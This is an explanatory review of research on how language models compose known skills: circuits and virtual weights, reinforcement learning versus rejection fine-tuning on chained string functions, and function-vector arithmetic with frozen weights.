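# Whether composing known skills requires new internal mechanisms or only rerouting of existing circuits

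## What is the difference between a new mechanism and a rerouted one?

A language model can often carry out two operations separately and still fail at a problem that requires one after the other. Further training can close the gap, but researchers disagree about how it changes the network. Training may add a new mechanism, meaning a computation stored in the weights that no part of the earlier network carried out. Or it may only reroute existing mechanisms, so that each part computes what it did before but receives input from different parts or is used on different occasions.

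To make the alternatives concrete, let f reverse a string and let g double every letter. From "abc", f produces "cba", and g turns "cba" into "ccbbaa". Each function is a primitive skill, and g(f(x)) is their composition. In *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025) taught a language model 25 functions, including these two, under meaningless names such as func_16, so that the model could not infer what a function does from its name.

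### Components, weights and activations

Nearly all large language models are transformers. A transformer splits its input into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and converts each token into a vector, a long list of numbers. This vector is the starting value of the residual stream at that token's position. A stack of layers then updates the stream. Each layer contains several attention heads and a feed-forward block, or MLP, all of which are called components. A component reads the stream by multiplying it by a matrix of input weights, computes something from the result, and adds its output back to the stream through a matrix of output weights. After the last layer, a final matrix converts the vector into a score for every possible next token. One run through all the layers is called a forward pass and yields one token. To write a longer answer, the model appends that token to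 its input and runs again.

*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the residual stream as a communication channel. The stream does no processing itself; at any layer, it is the sum of the original vector and the outputs of all earlier components. Attention heads move information between token positions, and MLP blocks process each position separately. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (Sawant and Krejčí, 2026) attributes much of the more abstract processing to the MLP blocks, which are also the hardest part of the network to interpret.

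Weights are numbers learned during training, after which they stay the same for every prompt. Activations are the numbers the network computes from a particular prompt. *Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases* (Olah, 2022) compares the weights to a compiled program and the activations to the program's memory while it runs. In this comparison, the ability to reverse strings is part of the program, while the reversed string "cba" exists only in memory, if it exists anywhere in the network.

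### How one component feeds another

No dedicated wire joins one component to another. Suppose that component A computes a vector a and has output weights W, so that it adds Wa to the stream. A later component B multiplies the whole stream by its own input weights, R. Because this step is linear, it splits into a separate term for each earlier component, and A's term is

R(Wa) = (RW)a.

The product RW therefore determines how much of A's output B reads, and in what form. Elhage and colleagues call such products "virtual weights". RW is not stored in the model, but it acts as a direct connection between A and B, even when many layers separate them. (The formula leaves out a rescaling of the stream at the start of each layer.) If A writes only into directions that R maps to zero, B computes what it would have computed without A. This can easily happen, because a head often works in 64 or 128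 dimensions of a stream that may have tens of thousands.

Now suppose that the components for g lie later in the network than those for f, and that f writes "cba" in directions that g's input weights ignore. Training can connect the two by changing f's output weights or g's input weights until RW delivers "cba" in a form that g can use. Rerouting can therefore involve weight changes, just as building a new mechanism can. The change is rerouting if the altered weights carry an old result to an old operation, and a new mechanism if they perform an operation that the network previously lacked.

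A prompt can reroute information without changing any weights. In an attention head, one set of weights determines which earlier positions the head draws on, and another determines what it copies from them. The choice of positions also depends on the activations, and so on the prompt. Elhage and colleagues studied an example in a two-layer transformer without MLP blocks. A head in the first layer draws mainly on the preceding token, so each position comes to hold a record of the token before it. Some heads in the second layer, which they named induction heads, match the current token against these records to find what followed the same token earlier in the text, then copy it as the prediction. This works even on repeated sequences of random tokens. The weights fix the connection between the two layers, but the information that passes through it varies with the text. A prompt can therefore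 redirect information only along connections that the weights already provide.

A large virtual weight between two components also doesn't prove that the network uses that connection. Superposition, the storage of more features than there are dimensions, can produce large virtual weights between components that never interact on real data, according to an article in the Transformer Circuits Thread, an online collection of interpretability research.

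### How researchers find a circuit

To learn which connections matter for a behaviour, researchers have to intervene in the network. They treat it as a graph of components (nodes) and connections (edges), and look for a circuit, which is a set of nodes and edges that together produce the behaviour. In *Towards Understanding Fine-Tuning Mechanisms of LLMs via Circuit Analysis*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025) ran models on pairs of clean and corrupted prompts, where the corruption might, for instance, swap addition for subtraction. They then estimated how much the difference along each edge affects the output, and kept the top 5 percent of edges. For the string example, a suitable corruption would replace the name of g with that of another function.

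A circuit is faithful if it reproduces the behaviour of the whole model. Wang and colleagues define faithfulness as 1 − |F(M) − F(C)| / F(M), where F(M) is the performance of the model and F(C) is that of the circuit alone. But a highly faithful circuit may not be unique. Sheng and Fu (2026), in *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared*, compared a dense and a sparse version of the same transformer and found that their circuits shared many attention heads. The overlap fell sharply when they chose at random among heads with equal scores. Whether a circuit appears to have "stayed the same" through training therefore depends partly on how it was extracted.

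### The training methods

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains a model to imitate example outputs. In rejection fine-tuning, researchers sample answers from the model itself, discard the wrong ones and train the model to imitate the rest. Yuan and colleagues used this method to teach their string functions. They collected correct worked answers while the prompt contained the function's definition, then deleted the definition before training, so the model had to store the function in its weights.

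Reinforcement learning (RL) also starts from the model's own answers, but it uses the incorrect ones too. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes a form of RL in which an automatic checker gives a reward of 1 if the final answer is correct and 0 otherwise. Training generally makes correct answers more likely and incorrect ones less likely. The reward does not include a demonstration of how to chain the steps.

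A common measure of what a model can do before and after such training is pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of k sampled answers is correct. A high pass@k before training suggests that the model could already produce correct answers but rarely did. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021) gives the usual estimate, which is the chance that k answers drawn without replacement from n samples, c of them correct, include at least one correct answer. With two correct answers among ten samples, the chance that five draws miss both is 56/252, so pass@5 is about 0.78.

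### Four ways to get from "abc" to "ccbbaa"

If a model knows f and g, fails at g(f(x)), and succeeds after training, the simplest explanation is that training connected f to the existing g. The old components still reverse and double, but the output of the first, "cba", now reaches the second. *Is Grokking Worthwhile?* (2026) describes this connection as missing for questions that require two facts in sequence. It reports that the deeper layers contain what the second step needs, but training never taught them to take the intermediate result as input. Where the connection exists, the circuit for the composition should look much like the two old circuits combined. Wang and colleagues found that they could approximate the circuit for calculations such as (61 − 45) × 45 by the union of one circuit for addition and subtraction and another for multiplication and division.

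Training can connect f to g by changing f's output weights or g's input weights, and this affects whether f also composes with other functions. If f's output weights change so that "cba" arrives in a form that many later functions accept, then a third function h, such as vowel removal, should work after f without practice. If only g's input weights change, the training does not help h work after f.

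Connecting existing circuits may also require additional components. In a transformer that predicts steps in short formal proofs, Sheng and Fu identified components that are in the circuit for proofs with several rules but not in the circuits for the single rules. Removing these "bridge" components lowered accuracy on the combined proofs but had little effect on the single-rule ones. Removal alone cannot show whether they are only adapters, which convert one component's output into another's input format, or whether they do some work that no single rule requires.

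Layers run in a fixed order, so connecting f's output to g will not help if g runs before f has finished. Training may then build a second copy of g in later layers. Wang, Yue and colleagues (2024), in *Grokked Transformers are Implicit Reasoners*, found something similar in small transformers that they trained from scratch on invented facts. The lower layers retrieved the first fact and the upper layers retrieved the second, so the second fact had to be stored again in the upper layers. Facts that had never served as a second step in training had no such copy, and the models failed on questions that needed one. A copy is hard to classify because new machinery performs an old operation. It seems more reasonable to count it as a new mechanism, because the later layers could not perform the operation before.

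Training may also produce a direct mapping from x to g(f(x)), with no intermediate result. At its simplest, this is a memorised table of answers, but it can also be a general rule. For example, letter i of the output is letter n + 1 − ⌈i/2⌉ of an n-letter input, where ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up. A network that had learned this rule would handle strings absent from its training data without forming a reversed string such as "cba", but the rule would not work for other pairs of functions.

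To tell a direct mapping from a chain, investigators try to decode the intermediate result from the residual stream partway through the forward pass. Khandelwal and Pavlick (2025), in *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?*, did this for tasks that a model solved correctly. They could decode the antonym when the model had to translate a word's antonym into Spanish, but not the director when it had to give the birth year of a film's director. They also looked for g(x), the result of applying the second function first, because some tasks permit either order. In the string example, doubling first gives "aabbcc", and reversing that still gives "ccbbaa". An investigator who found no trace of "cba" would therefore also have to look for "aabbcc" before concluding that the network took no intermediate step. Even if neither string could be decoded, the network could still hold one in a form the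 decoder misses.

Finally, the model can write "cba" as text and then apply g to it, which is known as chain-of-thought. The text re-enters the network at the first layer, so it no longer matters whether g sits before or after f, and the two don't have to be connected within a single pass. (Writing any string of several tokens takes several passes, so the difference here is that "cba" is in the text before the model begins its answer.) Prompting the model to write the steps may be enough, in which case no weights change. Otherwise, training has to make the model write the right step at the right time. Kong, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *From Reasoning Traces to Reusable Modules*, treat this as something to be learned in its own right, separating skills, such as a substitution in algebra, from routing mechanisms, such as the choice to reuse an earlier result. Their routing operates between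 written steps, however, and learning it need not involve any new connection from f's components to g's.

The four possibilities lead to different expectations, especially for combinations absent from training. "Unseen" can mean a new string for a familiar pair of functions or a new pair of functions, and a new pair is the better test.

| How the model composes | In the weights | In the circuits | On unseen combinations |
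|---|---|---|---|
| Connection from f to the existing g | Changes to f's output weights or g's input weights | Old components of both, with a stronger link; "cba" appears midway | New strings work; new pairs work where they share the altered link |
| Second copy of g in later layers | New content in later layers; the old g can remain | Components outside g's old circuit do the doubling; "cba" appears midway | New pairs work only if the second function also has a later copy |
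| Direct mapping from x to g(f(x)) | New content specific to this pair | No intermediate; disabling the old f or g need not affect the answer | New strings work if the mapping is a rule; new pairs fail |
| Intermediate written as text | No change if a prompt suffices; otherwise changes to when the model writes a step | Circuit for f in earlier passes, circuit for g in later ones | New pairs work if the model writes the step and knows both functions |

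The number of weights that training changed is not enough to tell which of the four possibilities occurred. A small change could create a connection, teach the model to write its steps, or perhaps store a compact direct rule. A large number of changed weights is no more informative. Elhage and colleagues point out that one could rotate the residual stream, along with every matrix that reads from it or writes to it, without changing the model's behaviour. Almost every stored weight would then differ, but each product RW, and so each connection, would stay the same.

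## Is knowing the parts enough, or must chaining be trained?

In the string experiment by Yuan and colleagues, a model that could apply each of 25 functions individually usually failed when a problem required two of them. More training on single functions barely helped, but training on pairs improved performance, even on functions that were not in the training pairs.

### Practice on single functions and on pairs

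Yuan and colleagues used Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Besides reversing and doubling a string, the functions it had to learn included removing vowels, alternating lower and upper case, and rotating the string. To teach them, the team generated 50,000 single-function problems with inputs of 3 to 10 letters. They sampled ten of the model's answers to each, dropped the problems it always solved, and fine-tuned it on the remaining correct answers, about 116,000 of them.

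For the second stage of training, they split the functions into one set for practice and another for testing. The problems were expressions such as func_2(func_16(x)), and the reward depended only on the final string. One copy of the model received RL on single functions, another on pairs, and a third on a mixture of both.

RL on single functions raised accuracy on them to about 90 percent. Accuracy on pairs of functions stayed below 25 percent, and on three or more it was close to zero. When the training included pairs, accuracy rose from about 5 to 30 percent on three functions and from 1 to 15 percent on four. The model cannot have memorised these combinations, because its RL problems contained none of the functions in the tests.

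Rejection fine-tuning on the same pairs worked much less well, even though each round used fresh answers from the latest version of the model. It reached 15 percent on pairs and at most 2.6 percent on three functions, while RL on pairs reached 64 and 27 percent. One possible reason, which the experiment did not test, is that several of the functions often leave a string unchanged. For example, removing repeated letters does nothing to "nar", so an answer that skips this step is still correct. Rejection fine-tuning imitates such answers and discards the wrong answers that skipping a step causes on other strings, whereas RL also learns from the wrong answers.

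The results also bear on whether RL only makes a model choose answers it could already produce. Yue and colleagues had found that models without RL often catch up with RL-trained ones when both get many attempts. Yuan and colleagues saw the same pattern on single functions and pairs. On five functions, however, the RL-trained model's advantage grew from about 4 percentage points with one attempt to about 25 with 1,024. Yuan and colleagues suggest that RL appears to add little on benchmarks where the starting model can already solve most problems.

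### Why a chain fails more often than its parts

A chain will fail more often than a single step. If a model gets each step right 90 percent of the time, and errors at different steps are independent, it should solve 0.9² = 81 percent of pairs, 73 percent of three-step chains and 66 percent of four-step chains. The model trained with RL on single functions fell far below this, so errors in individual functions cannot be its main problem. Even the model trained with RL on pairs solved only 64, 30 and 15 percent, respectively.

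To find out what else went wrong, Yuan and colleagues had another language model, Gemini-2.5-Pro, classify answers to three-function problems. Among models without RL on pairs, ignoring the composition accounted for more than half of the failures, and misreading its structure for more than 35 percent. One problem asked for the result of removing the vowels from "htoek", doubling each letter and then alternating the case. The correct chain is "htk", "hhttkk", "hHtTkK". After the first stage of training, the model answered "hToEk", which only alternates the case. The copy trained with RL on single functions answered "hTk", which leaves out the doubling. The copy trained with RL on pairs started by doubling the original string, but then started again and found the right answer.

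In these examples the model often did not attempt the missing step. The first stage of training may have contributed, since it consisted of about 116,000 answers that apply one function and stop. If so, some of the gain from RL on pairs came from undoing a habit that fine-tuning had created. Teaching the functions through more varied prompts could test this.

After RL on pairs, the classifier labeled no answers as ignoring the composition. It labeled 28.1 percent as correct and another 55 percent as following the right structure but misapplying a function. About 83 percent of answers therefore had the right structure, but only a third of those got every step right. The functions were evidently less reliable inside a chain than alone. Unfamiliar inputs are a likely cause. The first stage used strings of at most 10 letters, but doubling a 10-letter string and then appending its mirror image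 produces one of 40 letters.

A model's errors can also harm chains more than an average of 90 percent suggests. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the extreme example of a model that must insert the numbers 1 to 10 into a list, one after another, and gets only the last insertion wrong. It scores 90 percent on the ten insertions taken separately but fails the whole chain every time. The 73 percent figure for three steps assumes that errors are not concentrated on the inputs that chains produce.

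### What carries over to another task

Yuan and colleagues also tested their models on Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers by arithmetic to reach a target, such as making 99 from 95, 14 and 18 (95 + 18 − 14). None of the models had received RL on this task. A model that had learned the primitive skills of both tasks solved about 17 percent of three-number puzzles. RL on single string functions raised this to about 20 percent, and RL that included pairs of string functions raised it to 35 percent. With four numbers, the model trained on pairs of string functions solved about 6 percent of puzzles, and the others solved almost none.

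The transfer depended on the primitive skills. A model with the same string training but no training on Countdown failed completely. It is less clear what carried over, because a string problem states which operations to perform, while Countdown requires the model to search for them. A general tendency to keep working from intermediate results until the problem is finished would help with both.

Park, Kaur and Arora (2025), in *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, distinguish between solving longer Countdown puzzles and arranging operations in a new way at a familiar length. They used RL to train Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters on puzzles with three and four numbers. With 32 attempts per puzzle, the models then solved 68 to 75 percent of five-number puzzles and 41 to 45 percent of six-number ones.

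To test new arrangements, Park and colleagues removed from training every puzzle with a solution of the form A/B + C or one of its four-number extensions, such as A/(B + C) + D. The 1.5-billion-parameter model still learned to use these patterns, starting with the three-number form. It could already write all of them before RL, and training improved how well it matched them to puzzles. Before RL, it rarely wrote a pattern for a puzzle that the pattern solved, even when given 512 times the training budget.

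The models' reliability also depended on how the operations were arranged, so training on chains did not produce an ability that works equally well for every structure. The smallest model's four-number expressions whose last operation was division were correct 88 percent of the time when they divided one pair by another, 77 percent when they divided three numbers by one, and 61 percent when they divided one number by three, as in A/(B − C/D). Park and colleagues attribute the lowest figure to the order of writing, because the model has to commit to "A /" before writing the more complicated part. The difference between the last two arrangements was much smaller in the largest model (83 against 80 percent), and with subtraction it disappeared.

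### When no chain succeeds

Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman (2026) found in *Select and Improve* that RL does not always teach a model to chain what it knows. They trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on arithmetic modulo 11, with scrambled symbols for the numbers. In some problems the model must find the result of a series of operations, and in others it must find the unknown starting number. A composed problem links several of these in sequence, with each answer used in the next.

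All versions of the model first learned the individual problems through SFT, and one version also saw two-part compositions. Krishnamurthy and colleagues then applied RL to compositions of three to five parts. The version that had seen two-part compositions improved substantially, but the other did not improve at all, even though it could solve the sub-problems. Krishnamurthy and colleagues conclude that RL strengthens composition but does not teach it from scratch, and they note that this is in tension with the string experiment.

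The two experiments differ in how hard the RL problems were for the starting model. Yuan and colleagues used pairs, some of which the model could already solve, while the arithmetic experiment started with three-part problems. Both experiments use an RL method that samples several answers to the same problem and compares their rewards, so if every answer fails, there is nothing to reinforce. The arithmetic model trained without two-part examples may never have solved a training problem, but Krishnamurthy and colleagues do not report how often it did.

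In *Primitives and Paths*, Qu (2026) tested this explanation with two operations on five-digit strings. F moves the first digit to the end, and G adds 3 to the first digit, ignoring any carry. F turns 12345 into 23451, and G then gives 53451. Each problem contained two to four operations, with at least one F and one G. Before RL, Qu gave three small models different supervised training: on F alone, on F and G separately, or on either of these followed by 100 or 300 worked compositions. The table shows what percentage of the models' answers to held-out compositions were correct before and after RL.

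| Supervised training | Qwen3-1.7B | Gemma-3-1B | Qwen2.5-1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| F only | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0 |
| F, then 100 compositions | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0 |
| F, then 300 compositions | 0.3 → 17 | 0.1 → 23 | 0.5 → 40 |
| F and G separately | 0 → 0 | 0 → 48 | 0 → 0 |
| F and G, then 100 compositions | 6 → 45 | 55 → 98 | 5 → 31 |
| F and G, then 300 compositions | 75 → 99 | 96 → 99 | 19 → 87 |

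After separate training on F and G, all three models performed each operation almost perfectly. Yet none solved any of the 150 held-out compositions, even with 64 attempts at each. After RL, the two Qwen models still solved none. With 100 worked compositions added, they solved a few problems at the start, and RL improved them considerably.

Gemma seems to be an exception, since it rose from zero to 48 percent without any worked compositions. But Qu checked the training logs and found that, before RL began, Gemma had solved 6 of 2,000 training problems at least once in 64 attempts. A handful of successes may therefore be enough, and a score of zero on a test set doesn't guarantee that RL will have nothing to reward.

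This makes the proposed reconciliation plausible, but confirming it would require counting the early successes in the arithmetic experiment. RL's need for some success follows almost directly from how it works, so the more informative result is that models could perform each part perfectly and still fail every composition. Knowing the parts still mattered, because 100 compositions were enough for models that knew both operations but not for models that knew only F. All of these models are small, and a larger one might solve some compositions from the start, which would give RL something to reinforce.

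### From chains back to single steps

Even if practice on parts does not reliably teach chaining, practice on chains might teach the parts. He and colleagues compared RL on single operations with RL on chains, using tasks with lists, search trees and other data structures. A single-operation problem might be to insert 4 at position 2 of [1, 2, 3], counting from 0, which gives [1, 2, 4, 3]. A chain might continue by deleting the item at position 0 and inserting 5 at position 1, which gives [2, 5, 4, 3].

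RL on single operations improved those operations but gave little or no gain on chains that mixed insertions with deletions. RL on chains improved both. The pattern held for models from three families and in a small test on calls to software tools. Both groups trained for the same number of steps, but a chain contains more operations than a single problem, so the models trained on chains got more practice. That extra practice cannot be the whole explanation. In one task, a model had to split a list repeatedly, process the pieces and merge the results. All of the models were nearly perfect on the single operations, yet as the lists grew, the accuracy of the model trained only on those operations soon fell to almost zero on the full task.

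He and colleagues explain the asymmetry with two inequalities. Let ε be a model's average error on single operations. Let C be the largest ratio, over all inputs, between how often a correct chain meets an input and how often that input occurs in the single-operation data. Then

P(chain fails) ≤ C · ε.

For a chain of T steps that the model can follow to the end, C is at least T, and it is larger if chains produce inputs that are rare in the training data. In the example with ten insertions, C = 10 and ε = 0.1, so the bound is consistent with the model failing every time, which it does. Chain length does not matter when inferring accuracy on the first step from accuracy on the whole chain. If a wrong first step always ruins the answer, a model that solves 90 percent of chains must get the first step right at least 90 percent of the time.

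Extending this to single-operation problems assumes that the model treats an operation the same way alone as at the start of a chain. The experiment with F and G suggests that this assumption can be false. Before RL, the models that had seen G only inside 300 compositions solved a few whole compositions, each of which required G, but they succeeded at most 1 percent of the time when asked for G alone. Their earlier single-operation problems had always involved F, so they may have learned to apply F whenever a prompt contained only one operation. A model can thus be able to use a primitive skill in one context but not in another, which complicates any claim that it "already has" the parts.

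He and colleagues also found that training on chains brought only modest gains on tasks that required new operations, such as working in several dimensions. Supervised training on step-by-step solutions from a template worked well on problems of the training size, but performance dropped sharply on larger ones, where RL held up better.

### Skills and routing mechanisms

To study skills and routing mechanisms separately, Kong and colleagues used 24 of the string functions as skills and added ten routing mechanisms, which determine the input to each step. For example, the third step in a chain might receive only the first result, or the first and second results joined together.

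Starting from a model that had received SFT on three-step chains, they compared RL on single steps with RL on three-step chains. Accuracy on new four-step chains rose from 4.8 percent to 14.8 percent after RL on single steps and to 42.6 percent after RL on chains. RL on only three-step chains also raised accuracy on single functions by 43.7 percentage points over SFT alone. He and colleagues also observed this transfer from chains to parts.

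They then removed 8 of the 24 skills from the RL problems, although SFT had covered all of them. Accuracy on chains containing those skills fell. Adding the skills back as single-step problems partly restored accuracy, but the gain did not extend well to deeper chains. Adding chains that contained them restored much more. Kong and colleagues got a similar result when they removed one routing mechanism and then added back chains that used it. Here, shorter chains helped more than longer ones. A routing mechanism has no single-step version, because it selects from earlier results.

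This is compatible with the original string experiment, which made a different comparison. Yuan and colleagues showed that RL on one set of functions improved chains of other functions, so some of the ability transfers. Kong and colleagues showed that a model does better still if RL includes chains with the functions being tested. Chaining appears to have a general part and a part that depends on the particular skill.

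For their account of how RL separates the modules, Kong and colleagues consider some feature E of an answer, such as writing out the result of f before applying g. Let p be the share of sampled answers that have the feature. The reward gap is

Δ = P(correct | E) − P(correct | not E),

and among the correct answers, the share with E exceeds p by

p(1 − p)Δ / P(correct).

Suppose that 10 percent of answers include the result of f, and that half of these are correct, compared with 5 percent of the rest. Then 9.5 percent of all answers are correct, and about 53 percent of the correct ones include the result of f. Training on the correct answers would make this step much more common. If no answer includes it, there is nothing to amplify, which fits the results with F and G.

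The formula does not explain why RL did so much better than rejection fine-tuning, since both methods select correct answers and so should amplify the feature. The difference may come from RL's use of incorrect answers.

### Routing in text and routing in the network

In these experiments, "routing" refers to what a model writes. For Kong and colleagues, it means which earlier string enters the next step, and the expression in the prompt already specifies this. Krishnamurthy and colleagues use it for the choice between two methods, working forward from the start of a problem or backward from its result. After SFT on both methods, RL raised their model from 47 to 96 percent on longer problems, mainly because the model learned which method suited which problem. Models trained on only one method reached 51 and 58 percent.

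A model can learn either kind of routing without changing which of its components feed into which others. It could also form a new internal connection that doesn't show in the text, if it uses that connection to answer in a single forward pass.

Kong and colleagues include one analysis of a network's internals. They applied sparse autoencoders, which break activations into features meant to be easier to interpret, to Gemma-2-2b-it as it worked on mathematics problems. Some features corresponded to operations and others to the choice of operation. They used a different model from the one in their string experiments and did not compare it before and after training, so the analysis cannot show that RL altered any connections.

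The model's behaviour in the string experiment narrows down what RL could have changed. A direct mapping for one practised pair, or new copies of the practised functions in later layers, would not help with functions absent from practice. The change must therefore affect something the functions share, such as whether the model goes on to the next step and which string it takes as input. RL might have adjusted when existing components act, or it might have built a new mechanism for following nested expressions, and either would produce the same gains in accuracy.

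## Can known functions be combined without further training?

One way to separate these explanations is to test whether a model can chain two functions while its weights stay fixed. If it can, it must already have had the mechanisms to do so. A failure is less informative, because another prompt or intervention might have worked.

### Function vectors

Language models can pick up a task from examples in the prompt, an ability called in-context learning. For instance, given "hot → cold, up → down, dark →", a model may answer "light". In *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, Todd, Li and colleagues (2023) found that a few attention heads carry information about which task the examples demonstrate. They were also able to transfer this information to another prompt.

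One of their models was GPT-J, which has 6 billion parameters and 448 attention heads. For each task, they ran the model on prompts with correct examples and averaged every head's output at the last token. They then shuffled the answers in the examples, so that the prompt no longer revealed the task, and replaced one head's output with its average from the correct prompts. If the right answer became more probable, that head had helped to convey the task. They repeated this for every head and kept the ten with the largest average effect across tasks. The function vector for task t is the sum of these heads' average outputs:

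v(t) = ā₁(t) + ā₂(t) + … + ā₁₀(t).

To use the vector, they added it to the residual stream at the last token of a prompt that contained a new word but no examples, about a third of the way through the layers. Across six tasks, including antonyms, capital cities and past tenses, this raised GPT-J's accuracy from 5.5 to 57.5 percent. In the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2, accuracy rose from 8 to 84 percent. (These figures cover only the words that each model got right when it had ten examples.)

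The function vector is the same for every input word, so it cannot contain the answer. It also has much less effect in late layers, which suggests that the layers after it compute the answer. *Steerable but Not Decodable* (Nadaf, 2026) tested similar vectors on 12 tasks in six newer models. They worked best on tasks that a model could already do from a plain prompt such as "The opposite of X is", with correlations of 0.72 to 0.87. For instance, a vector for naming a word's broader category reached 90 percent in one model and under 9 percent in another. Nadaf concludes that function vectors redirect existing abilities rather than teach new ones.

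### Adding and subtracting tasks

Given the list "Italy, Russia, China, Japan, France", the task First-Copy returns "Italy", Last-Copy returns "France" and First-Capital returns "Rome". Todd and colleagues extracted a vector for each of these tasks and combined them into a vector for Last-Capital, which should return "Paris":

v(Last-Capital) = v(Last-Copy) + v(First-Capital) − v(First-Copy).

To see why this might work, suppose that each vector is the sum of a part that selects an item and a part that determines what to do with it. The right-hand side is then

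(last + copy) + (first + capital) − (first + copy) = last + capital.

The table shows GPT-J's accuracy, in percent, on eight such tasks when the model is given a prompt containing ten examples of the combined task, a function vector extracted from examples like these, or a vector built by arithmetic.

| What to return for the last item | Ten examples | Extracted vector | Vector from arithmetic |
|---|---|---|---|
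| First letter, capitalised | 75 | 76 | 95 |
| Word, capitalised | 91 | 64 | 76 |
| Capital of the country | 32 | 15 | 60 |
| Company that makes the product | 35 | 30 | 41 |
| Past tense | 89 | 18 | 29 |
| Plural | 90 | 28 | 29 |
| Antonym | 25 | 2 | 7 |
| French translation | 45 | 16 | 6 |

For past tenses and plurals, the arithmetic recovered only about a third of the model's performance when given examples. The extracted vectors did no better, so the weakness comes mostly from using a single vector for these tasks, not from the addition. Arithmetic did worse than extraction only on French translation.

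Todd and colleagues suggest that the arithmetic works because selecting a word and transforming it are separate parts of a task, which may rely on complementary mechanisms. If so, it is doubtful whether this is composition in the sense of g(f(x)). Answering "Paris" requires selecting a country and finding its capital, but the model already had to combine these operations in the prompts that produced the First-Capital vector. The arithmetic only changed which country it selected.

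Adding a vector for one function to a vector for another also can't represent which function comes first, because the sum is the same either way. Order matters for Qu's two operations on digits, F (moving the first digit to the end) and G (adding 3 to the first digit). Applied to 12345, they give 53451 if F comes first and 23454 if G does. The list tasks avoid this problem because their operations give the same result in either order, since the capital of the last country is also the last of the capitals. Vector addition therefore looks more like changing two settings of an existing procedure than like joining two procedures.

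Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) ran a stricter test in *Task-driven Layerwise Additive Activation Intervention*, using only vectors for single tasks. They kept Llama3-8B's weights fixed and used ten word pairs per task to optimise one vector for finding antonyms and another for translating into French. When they added the two vectors, 32 percent of the model's answers exactly matched the expected French antonym. The separate vectors gave correct answers 51 and 80 percent of the time, so the sum would be right about 41 percent of the time if their errors were independent. For German, the sum reached 24 percent, against an expected 32. Most of the ability to combine the steps was therefore available without training on the combination, although a vector optimised for the combined task reached 55 percent in both languages.

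Nguyen and colleagues report higher scores for translated synonyms, 64 percent in French and 60 percent in German. But a translation of a word's synonym is often also a translation of the word itself, so the model may have translated the word without finding a synonym. All of these tasks can also be done in either order, so they do not show that a sum of vectors could specify the order.

Yang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Chain-of-Thought*, worked in the opposite direction, looking for the individual steps within a combined task. Their prompts showed only inputs and final answers, such as "fast" and "Slow", its capitalised antonym. They averaged the residual stream over 100 such prompts and inserted the average into a prompt for one of the steps. In Llama-3.1-8B, this recovered 92 percent of the benefit of examples for antonyms but only 24 percent for capitalisation. When the combined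 task was to name the capital city of the last item in a list, it recovered 98 percent for naming capitals and 44 percent for selecting the last item. The 98 percent is weak evidence of a separate vector for capitals, since the combined task gives the same answer when the input is a single country. The 44 percent is stronger evidence of a separate vector, because the combined task would give the capital instead of the item itself.

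Other recent work has found tasks that a single vector cannot represent. In *Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning*, Dong, Jiang and colleagues (2025) used task vectors, which are similar to function vectors but replace the whole residual stream at one token. In Llama-7B, these vectors changed letters to upper case with 91 percent accuracy and to lower case with 99 percent. When the task was to switch each letter to the opposite case, accuracy fell to 55 percent, although the model reached 100 percent when given ten ordinary examples instead. With the task vector, the model usually produced the right letter but did not reliably choose the right case.

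Dong and colleagues explain this with a simplified transformer, in which a task vector works like a single example and limits the model to multiplying its input by a rank-one matrix W, whose outputs all lie on one line. To exchange x and y, W must satisfy Wx = y and Wy = x. Both x and y must then lie on that line, so y = cx for some number c. Then x = Wy = cWx = c²x, so c must be 1 or −1, and the exchange works only if y equals x or −x. The task vectors succeeded at copying, which fits y = x, and at antonyms, which Dong and colleagues match to y = −x.

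*Distributional Alignment as a Criterion for Designing Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (2026) similarly concludes that a fixed vector cannot reproduce the effect of examples, because that effect varies with the question. In *Revisiting the Systematicity in Negation in the Era of In-Context Learning*, Yanaka and Yamamoto (2026) found that vectors could make two models pick out a word such as "not" with 80 to 90 percent accuracy. Accuracy was only 0 to 50 percent when the models had to identify the words the negation applied to, even though the test included only sentences they had handled correctly when given ten examples. The frozen weights were therefore sufficient for these sentences, but the vectors did not reliably produce the correct answers.

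### Examples of parts and examples of chains

Examples in the prompt are a less restrictive way to combine functions, but accuracy depends on what they show. In *Do Large Language Models Have Compositional Ability?* (2024), Mistral 7B capitalised words with 99 percent accuracy and swapped them with 100 percent. When the prompt showed examples of each operation separately and the model had to do both, accuracy was 16 percent. Examples of the combination raised it to 95 percent. For the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2, they raised accuracy from 37 to 100 percent. Training on worked compositions also helped Qu's models, but it changed their weights.

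Some pairs of functions could be combined without examples of the combination. Mistral 7B combined capitalising words with adding one to numbers at 92 percent accuracy, possibly because neither operation depends on the other's result. *Learning Composable Chains-of-Thought* (2025) draws a similar distinction between tasks that feed one operation's output into the next and tasks that only join two outputs.

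Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025) studied this failure more closely in *Can Language Models Compose Skills In-Context?*, using nine combined tasks from the same test suite and 12 models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. The prompts marked each operation with an arbitrary symbol. An asterisk before two words meant replacing them with their opposites, and a hash sign after them meant swapping their order. "* Dry Lie" became "Wet Stand", "Sad Less #" became "Less Sad", and "* Rich Humble #" should become "Proud Poor". The models had already learned what opposites are, but they had to infer the symbols' meanings from the prompt.

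Adding examples of the combined task improved accuracy, but adding examples of the single operations generally reduced it, even though they demonstrated the skills that the combined task required. In Llama-13B, average accuracy fell by 7.5 percent when the number of examples per operation rose from 2 to 30. The models often carried out only one of the two operations. As Liu and colleagues added examples of opposites, more answers contained opposites in the original order. The models seemed to match the question to any example with a similar symbol and then apply the operation shown in that example. When the researchers gave the combined task unrelated symbols, extra examples of the single operations had almost no effect.

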